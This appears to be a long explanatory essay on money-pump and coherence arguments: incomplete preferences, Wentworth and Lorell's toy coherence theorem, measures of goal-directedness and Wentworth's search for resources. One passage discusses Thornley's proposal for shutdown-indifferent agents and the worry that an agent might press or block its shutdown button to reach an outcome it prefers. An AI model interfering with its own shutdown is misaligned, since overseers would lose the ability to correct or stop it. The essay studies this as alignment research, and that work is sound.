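Souring doesn't require a unit of loss or a way to add losses together. The waiter only has to know that the bitten slice is worse, so he can't tell how much worse off the diner is. If one diner loses a bite and another has to wait until her slice is cold, both have lost something, but we can't tell from the argument who has lost more.

He also can't offset losses against gains. The diner gave up a bread roll and a glass of wine to go round the cycle, but she also received a coffee. She was therefore better off in one respect, so she didn't end up with a soured version of what she started with.

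The waiter must also know some of her preferences before he tests the others. If he went only by this evening's choices, he would infer from her taking a bitten slice when she could have kept a whole one that she prefers bitten slices and has lost nothing. To show a loss, he has to learn in some other way that she prefers whole slices, for example by asking her or by offering her both kinds on another evening.

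The agent's own preferences can replace money in the argument that cycles are irrational, but only if we don't infer all of them from the choices we are testing. Using them is less arbitrary than choosing a good on the agent's behalf, but less useful to someone who sees only what the agent does and doesn't know what it likes.

### A painting and a piano

The definition of a loss matters more for completeness. Suppose Clara owns a painting by her grandfather, and a friend offers to swap it for his old piano. She can't say which she would rather have. She would like the painting less if it were scratched, but she still couldn't say whether she would rather have it or the piano.

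If Clara were indifferent between the painting and the piano, a scratch on the painting would make her prefer the piano, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of money makes that pile better. Gustafsson calls her attitude a preferential gap, which differs from indifference in that some small worsening of one option doesn't make her prefer the other. Without this feature, it would make no practical difference whether an agent was indifferent or had a gap.

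A single choice can't show that an agent's preferences are incomplete. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains that economists who infer preferences from purchases assume completeness from the start. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data developers use to align AI systems with human values on similar grounds. People generally have to say which of two alternatives they prefer and can't answer that they are unable to compare them. Forcing them to choose can make a fully rational person look less than fully rational.

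We can describe Clara with several utility functions. One might give the unscratched painting 10, the scratched painting 9 and the piano 5, and another might give them 5, 4 and 10. She prefers one thing to another only if every function gives it a higher number, so she prefers the unscratched painting to the scratched one but has no preference between the piano and either painting. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) proves a representation theorem of this kind. It quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The theorem describes incomplete preferences but doesn't show whether someone who has them can be exploited.

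The simplest attempt to exploit Clara takes two swaps. Her friend first offers the piano for the painting, then offers the painting back with a scratch. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and end up with a scratched painting when she could have kept it unscratched.

Clara may lose, if a loss means ending up with something she likes less than what she could have kept, but nothing forces her to. She could have refused either swap without acting against her preferences, whereas the cyclic diner's preferences required her to accept the bitten slice. The friend can't rely on the scheme, since he may end up with a painting instead of a piano.

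Gustafsson's answer is that Clara should refuse the first swap. It can't lead to anything she prefers to the painting, and it might lead to something worse. He then designs a second pump that exploits this caution:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | The painting with one scratch, and no more offers | She gets the second offer |
| Second | The painting with two scratches, and no more offers | She gets the third offer |
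| Third | The piano, and no more offers | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | The piano with a chipped key | She keeps the unscratched painting |

At the fourth offer, she might choose either the chipped piano or the painting. Being cautious, she therefore takes the undamaged piano at the third, since refusing might leave her with the chipped one and can't get her anything she prefers to the undamaged one. So at the second offer she is choosing between a painting with two scratches and an undamaged piano, and she might take either. At the first offer, she therefore accepts one scratch rather than risk two. She ends up with a scratched painting although she could have kept it unscratched.

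### Remembering what she turned down

Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that protects her. She never chooses anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. After swapping the painting for the piano, she won't take the scratched painting. In the longer pump, suppose she refuses the painting with one scratch. She then also refuses the one with two scratches, and if she refuses the piano, she also refuses the chipped piano. She ends up with either the undamaged piano or the unscratched painting.

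Thornley argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose she has turned down the painting and must now choose between two options, and the policy rules out one because she likes it less than the painting. The policy could conflict with her preferences only if she liked the other option even less. She would then like both options less than the painting, and since she looked ahead, she wouldn't have turned the painting down.

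Clara needs memory to follow the policy, but she doesn't have to remember every option she has turned down. If she has turned down both the unscratched and the scratched painting, she can forget the scratched one, because if she likes something less than the scratched painting, she also likes it less than the unscratched one.

The policy requires the agent to foresee her offers. Suppose she turns down a good job because she expects a better one, the better one falls through, and she has to choose between a poor job and no job. The policy rules out both, because she likes each less than the job she turned down. Thornley would blame her loss on what she didn't know, not on her preferences.

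*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences seems to work only for agents without memory. But memory helps Clara more than it helps the diner. If the diner follows Thornley's policy, she can refuse the bitten anchovy slice, then mushroom because she likes it less than bitten anchovy, and then pepperoni because she likes it less than mushroom. She keeps her whole slice, but only by refusing pepperoni when she would rather have it than anchovy, whereas Clara never has to refuse something she would rather have.

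Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, that an agent should stick to a plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that the rule would block his pump for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it, but he doesn't think rationality does. Clara's only reason for not planning to take the chipped piano was that she could have had an undamaged one. If she reaches the fourth offer, she can no longer have the undamaged one, so he sees nothing irrational in her taking the chipped one.

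Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require Clara to follow the policy. But Thornley is asking whether a capable AI system with incomplete preferences would keep losing things, and a system that follows the policy won't. Gustafsson also holds that the first swap is irrational even if Clara is certain she would keep the piano afterwards, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact choose later. This is hard to accept, because if she knows she will never take the scratched painting, she gives up nothing she prefers to the piano when she swaps the painting for it.

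*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this kind of policy into a formal rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and follows any of them that wasn't worse than some other acceptable plan earlier. The rule only breaks ties, so it never makes the agent choose against its preferences. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never ends up with something worse than it could have had from the start, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity, and *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) argues that it is all that rationality requires.

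Petersen extends the result to uncertain outcomes, but chance makes it less clear what counts as worse. Suppose one gamble gives Clara the unscratched painting on heads and the undamaged piano on tails, and another gives her the chipped piano on heads and the scratched painting on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two gambles give her. Yet the first gamble offers the same chances of a painting and a piano, with both in better condition. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that conflict in this case. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the first gamble because of these chances, but Statewise Maximality allows her not to, because the second gamble never leaves her with something she likes less. The second gamble is a soured version of the first only if we accept Stochastic Dominance.

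### Ruling out cycles isn't enough

Yudkowsky tried to combine Wald's theorem with two money pumps. In the pump for completeness, he proposed swapping goods that an agent can't compare in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, because an agent with no preference shouldn't object. He could swap Clara's painting for the piano, then the piano for the scratched painting, and then charge her a penny to remove the scratch.

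This works if having no preference means accepting every swap. But if Clara follows Thornley's policy, she refuses the second swap even though she has no preference against it. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of behavior that is incoherent but not dominated. Another participant suggested an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it has more apples or more bananas, and no fewer of either. If this agent follows Thornley's policy, it never ends up with fewer apples and no more bananas than it could have had, but no single utility function represents its preferences.

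Thornley also objected that Yudkowsky's pump for transitivity, which charges a penny for each swap around a cycle, shows only that preferences shouldn't be cyclic. Suppose a diner prefers anchovy to mushroom and mushroom to pepperoni, but has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Her preferences aren't transitive, but they don't form a cycle, so a waiter can't charge her for swaps around one. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) makes the same criticism of the classic money pump.

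A commenter found a money pump that works on such a diner if she is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni. She starts with pepperoni, pays $1 to switch to mushroom and another $1 to switch to anchovy, and then accepts $1 to switch back to pepperoni. She ends up with the pizza she started with and $1 less. Thornley agreed that this works. But if she has a preferential gap between the two instead, an extra dollar may not be enough to make her switch back.

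Another commenter suggested first letting the diner with a gap choose between anchovy and pepperoni. If she picked pepperoni, she would then pay a penny to switch to mushroom and another to switch to anchovy, ending up two cents poorer than if she had picked anchovy at first. Thornley replied that if she knows which offers are coming, she can see that choosing pepperoni means ending up with anchovy minus two cents, so she will choose anchovy at the start.

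Gustafsson has pumps for these other violations of transitivity, but his argument there assumes completeness, as does his argument for independence. If the pump for completeness fails, his case for transitivity and independence no longer applies to agents with incomplete preferences. His argument against cycles of strict preference doesn't depend on completeness.

### Does Clara act as if she could compare them?

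In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth raised a different problem. An agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If Clara swaps the painting for the piano and then refuses the scratched painting, she appears to rank the piano first, the painting second and the scratched painting third.

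Petersen replied that one such sequence doesn't tell us what Clara would do next time. Suppose we repeatedly offer her choices among the unscratched painting, the scratched painting and the piano, and she sometimes takes the piano and sometimes the unscratched painting. If she were indifferent between those two, she would always choose the piano over the scratched painting, but she sometimes chooses the scratched painting. No ranking of the three fits both sets of choices. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point about someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either.

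Another commenter replied that complete preferences can always explain the choices afterwards. That is true if the outcomes include everything that happened before, as with the utility functions over whole histories. But such preferences wouldn't help us predict whether Clara will take the piano tomorrow.

The disagreement matters because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down. Such an agent would have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so it would have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Wentworth worried that an agent following Petersen's rule might choose and carry out a plan that involves pressing the button or preventing anyone from pressing it. Petersen agreed that the rule alone wouldn't prevent this and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

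Wentworth suggested looking for gaps in what an agent will pay for. The agent should spend nothing to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but should still spend resources to improve what happens in either case. To apply his test to Clara, suppose she would pay $5 to have the scratch removed from the painting. On one occasion she refuses to pay $1 to swap the scratched painting for the piano, and on another she refuses to pay $1 to swap the piano for the unscratched painting. If she had a dollar value for each, the piano would be worth at most $1 more than the scratched painting, and the unscratched painting at most $1 more than the piano. Removing the scratch would then be worth at most $2 to her, not $5. So her choices reveal a gap, unless she dislikes swapping for its own sake. But we had to add up dollars to find the gap, so the test still depends on a resource.

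The test also depends on offering the swaps separately. If Clara has the scratched painting and knows that both swaps are available in turn, she can get the unscratched painting for $2. Refusing both would mean missing something worth $5 to her. One of Petersen's critics argued that such an agent must either give up a sure gain or move between things it supposedly can't compare. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with either the piano or the unscratched painting, so the gap in its preferences between those two remains. But if Clara looks ahead, she will never keep the scratched painting, even though she has no preference between it and the piano. The critic worried that an AI agent might interfere with its shutdown button for the same reason, if that led to something it preferred to its present situation.

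## Can a distant goal replace the resource?

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and David Lorell, August 2024) uses no trades and requires neither money nor advance knowledge of what the agent likes. It does assume that the agent cares only about the state of the world at some later time, not about what happens before then.

### A day of free swaps

Suppose an agent has a cookie, a carrot or a pizza. Once in the morning and once at noon, it can keep its food or swap it. It can swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie. The swaps are free, and all that matters is which food it has in the evening.

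This is a simple Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the next state. The state is the food and the time of day. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, including states it never reaches.

If we know what each food is worth in the evening, we can work backwards to find out what it is worth earlier. Suppose a cookie is worth 5 in the evening, a carrot 1 and a pizza 2:

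| Food | Value in the morning | Value at noon | Value in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Carrot | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Pizza | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A pizza is worth 5 at noon because the agent can still swap it for a cookie. In general, if V(S, t) is the value of state S at time t, then

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach next.

This is a Bellman equation. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest value it can reach.

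Now suppose we don't know the evening values, but we see that the agent always swaps. If this policy is optimal, a carrot must be worth at least as much as a cookie in the evening, because the agent gives up a cookie for a carrot at noon. By the same reasoning, a pizza must be worth at least as much as a carrot, and a cookie at least as much as a pizza. All three must therefore be worth the same, and in that case every policy is optimal.

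Never swapping fails in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is an agent that could go from any state to any other but always stays where it is. (A real rock passes the test, because it can't go anywhere else and so never turns anything down.)

### The proof

The theorem shows that some policies are optimal for no final values except equal ones, and it identifies which policies these are.

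If an optimal policy moves to state A when it could have moved to B, then A is worth at least as much as B at that time. Following the policy from A to the end leads to a final state with the same value as A, and the same is true for B. So every choice, however early, implies that one final state is worth at least as much as another. For example, the agent that always swaps trades a cookie for a carrot in the morning. If it has a carrot at noon, it ends up with a pizza, and if it has a cookie at noon, it ends up with a carrot. So a pizza must be worth at least as much as a carrot in the evening.

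If these comparisons lead from every final state to every other, all the final values must be equal. Otherwise, we can group the final states that the comparisons connect in both directions. No cycle connects different groups, so we can rank the groups and give higher groups higher values. The policy is optimal for these values because it always moves to a state from which it ends up at least as well off as it would from any alternative.

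When a few options form a cycle, options outside it can still differ from them in value. If the agent also chose soup whenever it could, soup could be worth more than the three foods in the cycle. Wentworth and Lorell say their result holds approximately for agents that are approximately optimal. If each choice at noon can fall short of the best one by at most 1 point, the evening values of the three foods can differ by at most 2.

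This is a kind of loss without money. If the agent prefers at least one food to another in the evening, always swapping will sometimes leave it with something worse than it could have had, even if nobody tries to exploit it. But if it is indifferent between the foods, it loses nothing, like the diner who went round the cycle for free.

One commenter objected that assigning utilities to outcomes assumes most of what a coherence theorem should prove. The theorem assumes less than this objection implies, since it starts with a policy, and the question is whether any values fit it. But it gives an agent that cares about nothing in the evening no reason to change.

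### Checking values without knowing the goal

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay from earlier in 2024, Wentworth explains the Bellman equation by comparing it to a cache, a store of results that a program keeps to avoid recalculating them. Suppose a program stores the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, we know there is an error without checking the rest, because 3 and 5 don't add up to 11.

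We can check an agent's values in the same way. Wentworth describes a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and scores points for the final number. From 23, the available moves lead to 22, 23, 25 or 70. The value of 23 after five turns must therefore equal the highest of those four numbers' values after six turns, however many points each final number earns. The points set only the values at the end, and the rules of the game set the conditions on all earlier values.

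An observer can therefore look for errors in an agent's values without knowing its goal. Wentworth concludes that a system whose values violate these conditions doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong, because doubling all of an agent's noon values would stop them from matching its evening values without changing its choices. The theorem about policies avoids this problem because it is only about what the agent does.

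### Rewards along the way

The result depends on the agent getting no rewards before the evening. If each swap earned the agent 100 points, always swapping would be optimal given the evening values in the table. We can make any policy optimal this way by rewarding each action it prescribes with more points than anything later could be worth.

Early rewards can also justify any set of values. A carrot that can't lead to anything worth more than 2 can still be worth 7 at noon if holding it then earns 5 points. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a similar result for a model in which agents choose partly at random. Even if an observer knows the optimal policy perfectly, many rewards fit it, one for each possible value function.

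Wentworth and Lorell compare the theorem to the laws for an electric field in a vacuum. A field can take almost any shape if we can put charges wherever we like, but in empty space its shape is much more limited. Similarly, a policy can do anything where there are rewards, but must meet certain conditions where there are none. They allow the agent occasional rewards along the way, provided there are long stretches without any.

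People often care about both the result and how they reach it. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt and to act honourably. Suppose Bob pays off his whole debt rather than half when he can do either honestly, but honestly pays off half when he could pay off the whole debt only by fraud. If the fraud would leave no trace, the theorem implies that being free of debt and owing half are worth the same to him. That is plainly wrong, because Bob does have the distant goal of getting out of debt, and the theorem shows only that it isn't his only goal.

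### Paths that never meet

Suppose the agent keeps a diary of its choices that nobody can erase, and we count the diary as part of the state. Swapping a cookie only in the morning and swapping it only at noon both leave the agent with a carrot, but in different final states, because the diary entries differ. Since every path leaves a different diary, no two paths lead to the same state.

If the agent has at least one real choice, any policy is then optimal for some set of final values that are not all equal. We can score each final state by subtracting one point from 0 for every choice in its diary that departs from the policy. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can avoid losing more points only by following the policy from then on. This is like awarding points for following a policy over a whole history, except that here the points depend only on the final state.

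A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* pointed out that the theorem becomes trivial if the agent always starts in the same place and its possible paths branch and never rejoin. Wentworth and Lorell's side accepted this as "technically correct". Another commenter described a building where a visitor can reach either of two prize rooms, A and B, from the front door or the side door. If only the room matters, a policy of going to A from the front door and B from the side door is optimal only when the rooms have equal value. But if the final state records which door the visitor used, the policy can be optimal when the final states have unequal values.

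This is a serious limitation for language models. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the "state" usually means all the text so far. A given text can be built up from its beginning in only one way, so different paths never lead to the same state. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* noted that every language model is therefore coherent by this test, and found that unsatisfying.

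The physical world may be like the diary. If the laws of physics preserve all information, a preference for never lying could in principle be a preference about the exact positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050. The commenter who raised this point considered it an irrelevant technicality because people can't measure such differences. Someone who cares only about what a history ledger will contain in 2050, for example, could do anything for 25 years and then hack the ledger.

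This reply seems right, but it requires an observer to choose which differences between molecules to ignore, just as the waiter had to decide that a colder anchovy slice was still the same slice.

### Putting the purse back

In the waiter's original case, suppose each swap costs $1 and the agent makes three choices a day instead of two. It starts with a cookie and $10 and always swaps, so it ends up with a cookie and $7. If the state includes only the food, this policy is consistent only with valuing all the foods equally. Adding the agent's money to the state makes the same policy optimal for an agent that wants to end the day as poor as possible.

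To rule this out, we have to assume that more money is better, all else equal. Then the policy can't be optimal, because the agent could have kept both the cookie and its $10. But "more is better" is the first of the two conditions for a resource, so the theorem can do without a resource only if it doesn't cover waste.

An observer also has to choose the final time. Suppose an agent wants a pizza at noon and doesn't care what happens after that, so it spends the afternoon swapping one food for another. An observer who chooses the evening as the final time will conclude that the agent has no goal. Choosing too early a time is less harmful. If an agent wants a cookie in the evening, it may pursue a pizza in the morning as a means of getting one. An observer who stops at noon will see that the agent is pursuing something, but may think the pizza is its final goal.

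In the comments, one critic argued that everything optimizes something under some description of the world. The reply was that the theorem assumes only a notion of space and time, which is a much weaker assumption than a notion of resources. This is true of the proof, but an observer who knows where and when to look still doesn't know whether to count the diary.

A third participant argued that no physical system could use the strangest descriptions, because they would take too long to write down. The critic answered that less extreme descriptions can still differ in which goals they make simple. Under a common rule that halves a goal's prior probability for each extra bit in its description, a difference of 20 bits changes the probability by a factor of about a million.

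### When the agent can't see its food

Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They expect it would be easy to let chance affect which state comes next. But they say that hiding part of the current state from the agent "completely destroys the proof".

Suppose the agent's food is in a closed box. It wants a pizza in the evening and thinks it probably has a carrot, so it swaps at noon. Because it can't see inside, it would also swap if the box held a cookie or a pizza. An observer who can see inside would find that the agent swaps whatever the box holds and conclude that it values the three foods equally, although it is sensibly pursuing a pizza. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to work out the agent's beliefs as well as its values. Wentworth and Lorell would like a theorem that derives both.

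### Measuring coherence in trained policies

Researchers have tried to measure how much of this kind of coherence a policy has. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, an essay from March 2024, defines a policy's coherence as one probability divided by another. The first is the probability of getting the policy by drawing rewards at random and picking an optimal policy for them. The second is the probability of getting it by picking every action at random.

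We can calculate this for the agent's choice at noon. It either keeps or swaps each of the three foods, so there are eight policies. If we draw the evening values at random, each of the six possible rankings has a 1/6 chance and makes a different policy optimal. These six policies have a coherence of (1/6) / (1/8) = 4/3. The other two, always swapping and always keeping, have a coherence of 0.

Larger environments have too many policies for an exact calculation, so the essay uses a classifier, a program that learns to judge which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from random rewards, the estimated coherence is p/(1 − p). In 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states each, the best clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) reports that policies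 with higher ratings stayed in place less often, which fits Wentworth and Lorell's example of the agent that never moves.

*Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies* describes a test of classifiers on Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger. The classifiers learned to distinguish policies trained on random rewards at the end of the game from policies trained on random rewards throughout. They also rated good Taxi policies lower after the experimenters changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

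But the ratings of ordinary Taxi policies began to fall after about 10,000 games of training, even though policies trained for 20,000 games played almost perfectly. The classifier had learned only from policies with much less training, so it may have been detecting signs of short training as well as coherence.

The method also failed on CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The cart and pole almost never return to exactly the same position and speed, so the method could not distinguish rewards at the end from rewards everywhere. The proposed solution was to divide the positions and speeds into ranges and treat everything within a range as one state. This may well work, but how often paths meet would then depend on how wide the experimenters made the ranges.

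Xu and Rivera tried a related method on LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every token in a text and others to predict only one or ten random tokens. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, even on a second set of texts. This shows that the kind of training affects a model's internal activity, but it is weak evidence about goals, since a model that learns from one token in each text needn't have a distant goal.

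*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how well a utility function predicts what an agent does. The measure is defined relative to one utility function, a class of them, or a set of variables, so the experimenter still has to choose what the goal might be about. In tests on a small grid world, the score fell towards zero as the agent's actions were made more random. It also fell when the target area was enlarged. The agent still went to the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares explained its behaviour better than its real goal did.

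*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. For example, the agent must see everything relevant and maximize its utility perfectly, and the observer must be able to design the agent's environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

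*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are. This is only partly right for the policies in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Once an observer has chosen the states and the final time, whether any unequal values fit a policy is a matter of fact. But two observers can reach opposite answers about the same agent if only one of them counts its diary as part of its state.

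## Can causal structure show what the resources are?

So far an observer has always had to decide what to count, whether dollars, lives or diary entries, and different choices have led to different verdicts on the same agent. In 2022 Wentworth asked whether physics could determine what counts as a resource. Suppose we have a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics. We know the state of every part and the rules by which the parts change, but not which parts are agents or what they want. What program could we run to list the resources in that world?

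Wentworth wanted to use resources to find agents, so the program can't identify the resources by first finding agents and noting what they try to get. If we knew the resources, we could look for systems that don't waste them. Calling such a system an agent would then mean more than saying that a rock maximizes the utility of staying where it is.

### The cashier and the assembly line

Wentworth proposed an answer in his next essay, *Distributed Decisions*. It describes a company where people make most decisions using local information. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happened at station 13 of the assembly line in Shenzhen. But if station 13 starts spending 10 cents more on each item, the cashier will have to charge her customers about 10 cents more. If the line shuts down for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's cashiers will have to sell 10,000 fewer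 in total.

The shop and the factory each involve thousands of details, but they affect each other mainly through dollars and items. Wentworth proposes that quantities like these are the resources. An observer can find them without asking what anyone wants. He looks for parts of the world where most of what happens depends on local details, and then for the few quantities that connect those parts.

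This fits well with the idea of waste. Suppose the marketing department runs a set of ads, a, at a cost of c(a), out of a company budget of B. Apart from the sales the ads bring in, the rest of the company depends on them only through the money left over. If V(m) is the best result the other departments can get with m dollars, they get

V(B − c(a)).

The choice of actors and lettering enters this formula only through the cost. If V rises with money, paying more than necessary for the same ads is a waste. (The slope of V is the shadow price of money.) Wentworth concludes that the marketing department should act as though it had a utility function over ads, because otherwise it could run the same ads for less.

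We can reach the same idea by starting from a distant goal. If someone wants to buy a house in ten years, very little of what she does today will affect that goal except how much she saves, so her savings are the candidate resource.

### What survives a long chain of messages

Wentworth argued that we should expect distant parts of the world to affect each other through only a few quantities. He relied on *The Telephone Theorem*, a result he had published in 2021 and named after the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next.

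Suppose the players pass on a yes or a no, along with a number of claps. They always count the claps correctly, but each listener has a 10% chance of mishearing the answer. The chance that the nth listener hears the original answer is

½(1 + 0.8ⁿ),

which is 90% for the first listener, 55% for the tenth and 50.6% for the twentieth. By then the answer is hardly better than a guess, but the number of claps is still right.

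To state this in general, let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message that the nth listener hears. Mutual information, written I(M₀; Mₙ), measures how much one of them tells us about the other. Each listener learns about the original only through the player before, so

I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ …

These numbers never rise and can't fall below zero, so they approach a limit. Close to the limit, each step loses almost nothing. So in the long run, the players have either lost a piece of information or are passing it on almost perfectly.

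Passing it on perfectly requires something to stay the same. Suppose one player hears m, the next hears m′, and no information about the original is lost between them. The second message never adds anything to the first, so P(M₀ | m, m′) = P(M₀ | m). Since nothing was lost, the first message doesn't add anything to the second either, so P(M₀ | m, m′) = P(M₀ | m′). It follows that

P(M₀ | m) = P(M₀ | m′).

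If f maps each message to the probabilities it implies for the original, then f has the same value for both messages. That value contains all the surviving information and corresponds to the number of claps in the game.

The same reasoning applies to physics, because influences have to pass through whatever lies between cause and effect. If we measure a toaster's temperature from across the room, the layers of air between us and the toaster are the players. For a box of gas, we can treat successive moments as the players. Collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Physicists describe a gas by these quantities, or by temperature, density and pressure, which contain the same information.

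Sometimes a quantity stays the same only in the limit. Suppose we cut two pieces of string to match a third, throw the third away, and then do the same with each new piece. Each cut has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. After ten rounds we have 1,024 strings, and a typical one is off by about 3.2 mm. But the average length is much more accurate. Round n adds an error with a variance of only 1/2ⁿ to the average, and

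1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

so the average is typically off by no more than about 1 mm, however long we continue. In this case the surviving quantity comes from adding up the parts. Wentworth suspected that every quantity which stays the same only in the limit works roughly this way, but he didn't know.

### What the theorem leaves open

In a long 2023 review of Wentworth's work on abstraction, three researchers pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. If every player repeated the message perfectly, the theorem would still hold, but the summary would be as long as the message. This matters for *Distributed Decisions*, which cites the theorem as showing that distant parts interact through a relatively small summary. Wentworth agreed that he had claimed too much and said he had been relying on intuitions from physics.

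The reviewers also thought that most useful summaries exist at moderate distances, while the theorem is about the limit as distance grows. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Similarly, the company's accounts connect New York and Shenzhen this year but will probably make no difference to anything in a million years. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too.

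Another problem is that the theorem ignores how hard information is to use. An encrypted copy of the factory's accounts may contain everything in the original, but the cashier couldn't use it to set her prices.

The reviewers' most serious objection, for anyone looking for resources, is that what the parts have in common depends on how we divide the world into parts. They gave the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If we describe each particle by its position, the two descriptions share information, because we can tell from either one which side both particles are on. If we instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles, we can tell the side only from the midpoint, so the two descriptions no longer share that information.

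Wentworth replied that physics gives us a strongly preferred division, into neighbouring patches of space. One reviewer doubted this, because physicists often find the midpoint description reasonable. Wentworth's answer seems to work better for particles than for companies, because we could divide a company by shop or by product line, and the quantities that connect shops may differ from those that connect product lines. A later critic of this research argues similarly that even the thermodynamics of gases depends on how coarsely an observer chooses to describe the molecules.

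### Where the adding up would come from

A quantity that survives over a long distance needn't be a sum, but amounts of a resource have to add up across decisions. In *Maxent and Abstractions*, also from 2022, Wentworth argued that summaries of distant things usually are sums. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the details of a system and λ a high-level variable that summarizes it. He expected the probabilities of the details to have the form

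P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = h(x₁, …, xₙ) × exp(λ[f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)]) / Z(λ).

Each term fᵢ depends on only a small part of the system (in the full version, on xᵢ and its immediate causes). The factor h doesn't involve λ, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Relative to h, this is the maximum-entropy (most uncertain) distribution for a given average value of the sum. In physics, the sum might be the energy of a gas, and λ would depend on the temperature.

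We can see how this works with the company's customers. Suppose 1,000 people visit its shops and each buys an item with probability p, independently of the others. Let xᵢ be 1 if the ith person buys and 0 if not. If k people buy, the probability of that exact pattern of purchases is

pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × exp(k ln[p/(1 − p)]).

This has the required form, with fᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ and λ = ln[p/(1 − p)]. A planner in Shenzhen who wants to know how eager the customers are needs only k, the sum of the xᵢ. If one shop sold 120 items and the other 80, she can use the total of 200 without knowing who bought what. Similarly, if each xᵢ were a decision made somewhere in the company, fᵢ(xᵢ) would be the amount that decision adds to the total.

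λ is a Lagrange multiplier. It measures how much the maximum uncertainty changes when the average of the sum changes, so it is like a shadow price, except that the objective is uncertainty rather than something an agent wants.

Wentworth gave two arguments for this form and called both partial. The first extends the Telephone Theorem. Each step in the chain mixes possibilities together, which makes the distribution more uncertain but leaves some quantities unchanged. The distribution should therefore approach the most uncertain one that those quantities allow. Wentworth described the argument as hand-wavy, though he had checked the result by computer for small systems. But the messages in this argument travel along a single line, so it can't show that the surviving quantity is a sum over many places, which is the part of the form needed for resources.

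The second argument is about information that a system records in more than one place. Suppose we repeatedly pick one detail of the system and redraw it at random, given all the others. This preserves the speed of a gear, which can be worked out from any patch of the gear, but not the exact velocity of one atom.

Wentworth then applied a generalized version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. In episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he explained that the original theorem is about repeated independent measurements of the same thing. A summary whose size doesn't grow with the number of measurements can hold everything relevant only if the probabilities have the exponential form. His version covers networks of causes and allows a limited number of terms that don't have this form. He didn't know whether the information that survives redrawing is the same as the information that survives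 over a distance when approximation is allowed.

The second argument has since weakened. It requires the probabilities after many redraws to factor according to the same network of causes as before. Wentworth later concluded that his proof of this was wrong, and according to the 2023 review, he then thought there was an 80% chance that the result itself was false. *Distributed Decisions* relies on these arguments for its claim that summaries add up, so that claim now has little support beyond examples such as dollars and molecules.

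### Is more of it better?

Even if the additive form were right, it wouldn't show that more of the quantity is better. Since

λf = (−λ)(−f),

we can reverse the signs of both the quantity and its multiplier without changing any probabilities. An observer who knows only the probabilities can't tell whether to count items sold as a good or as a cost.

If there are two quantities, he can also mix them. Let D be dollars and N items, with multipliers λ and μ. Then

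λD + μN = ½(λ + μ)(D + N) + ½(λ − μ)(D − N).

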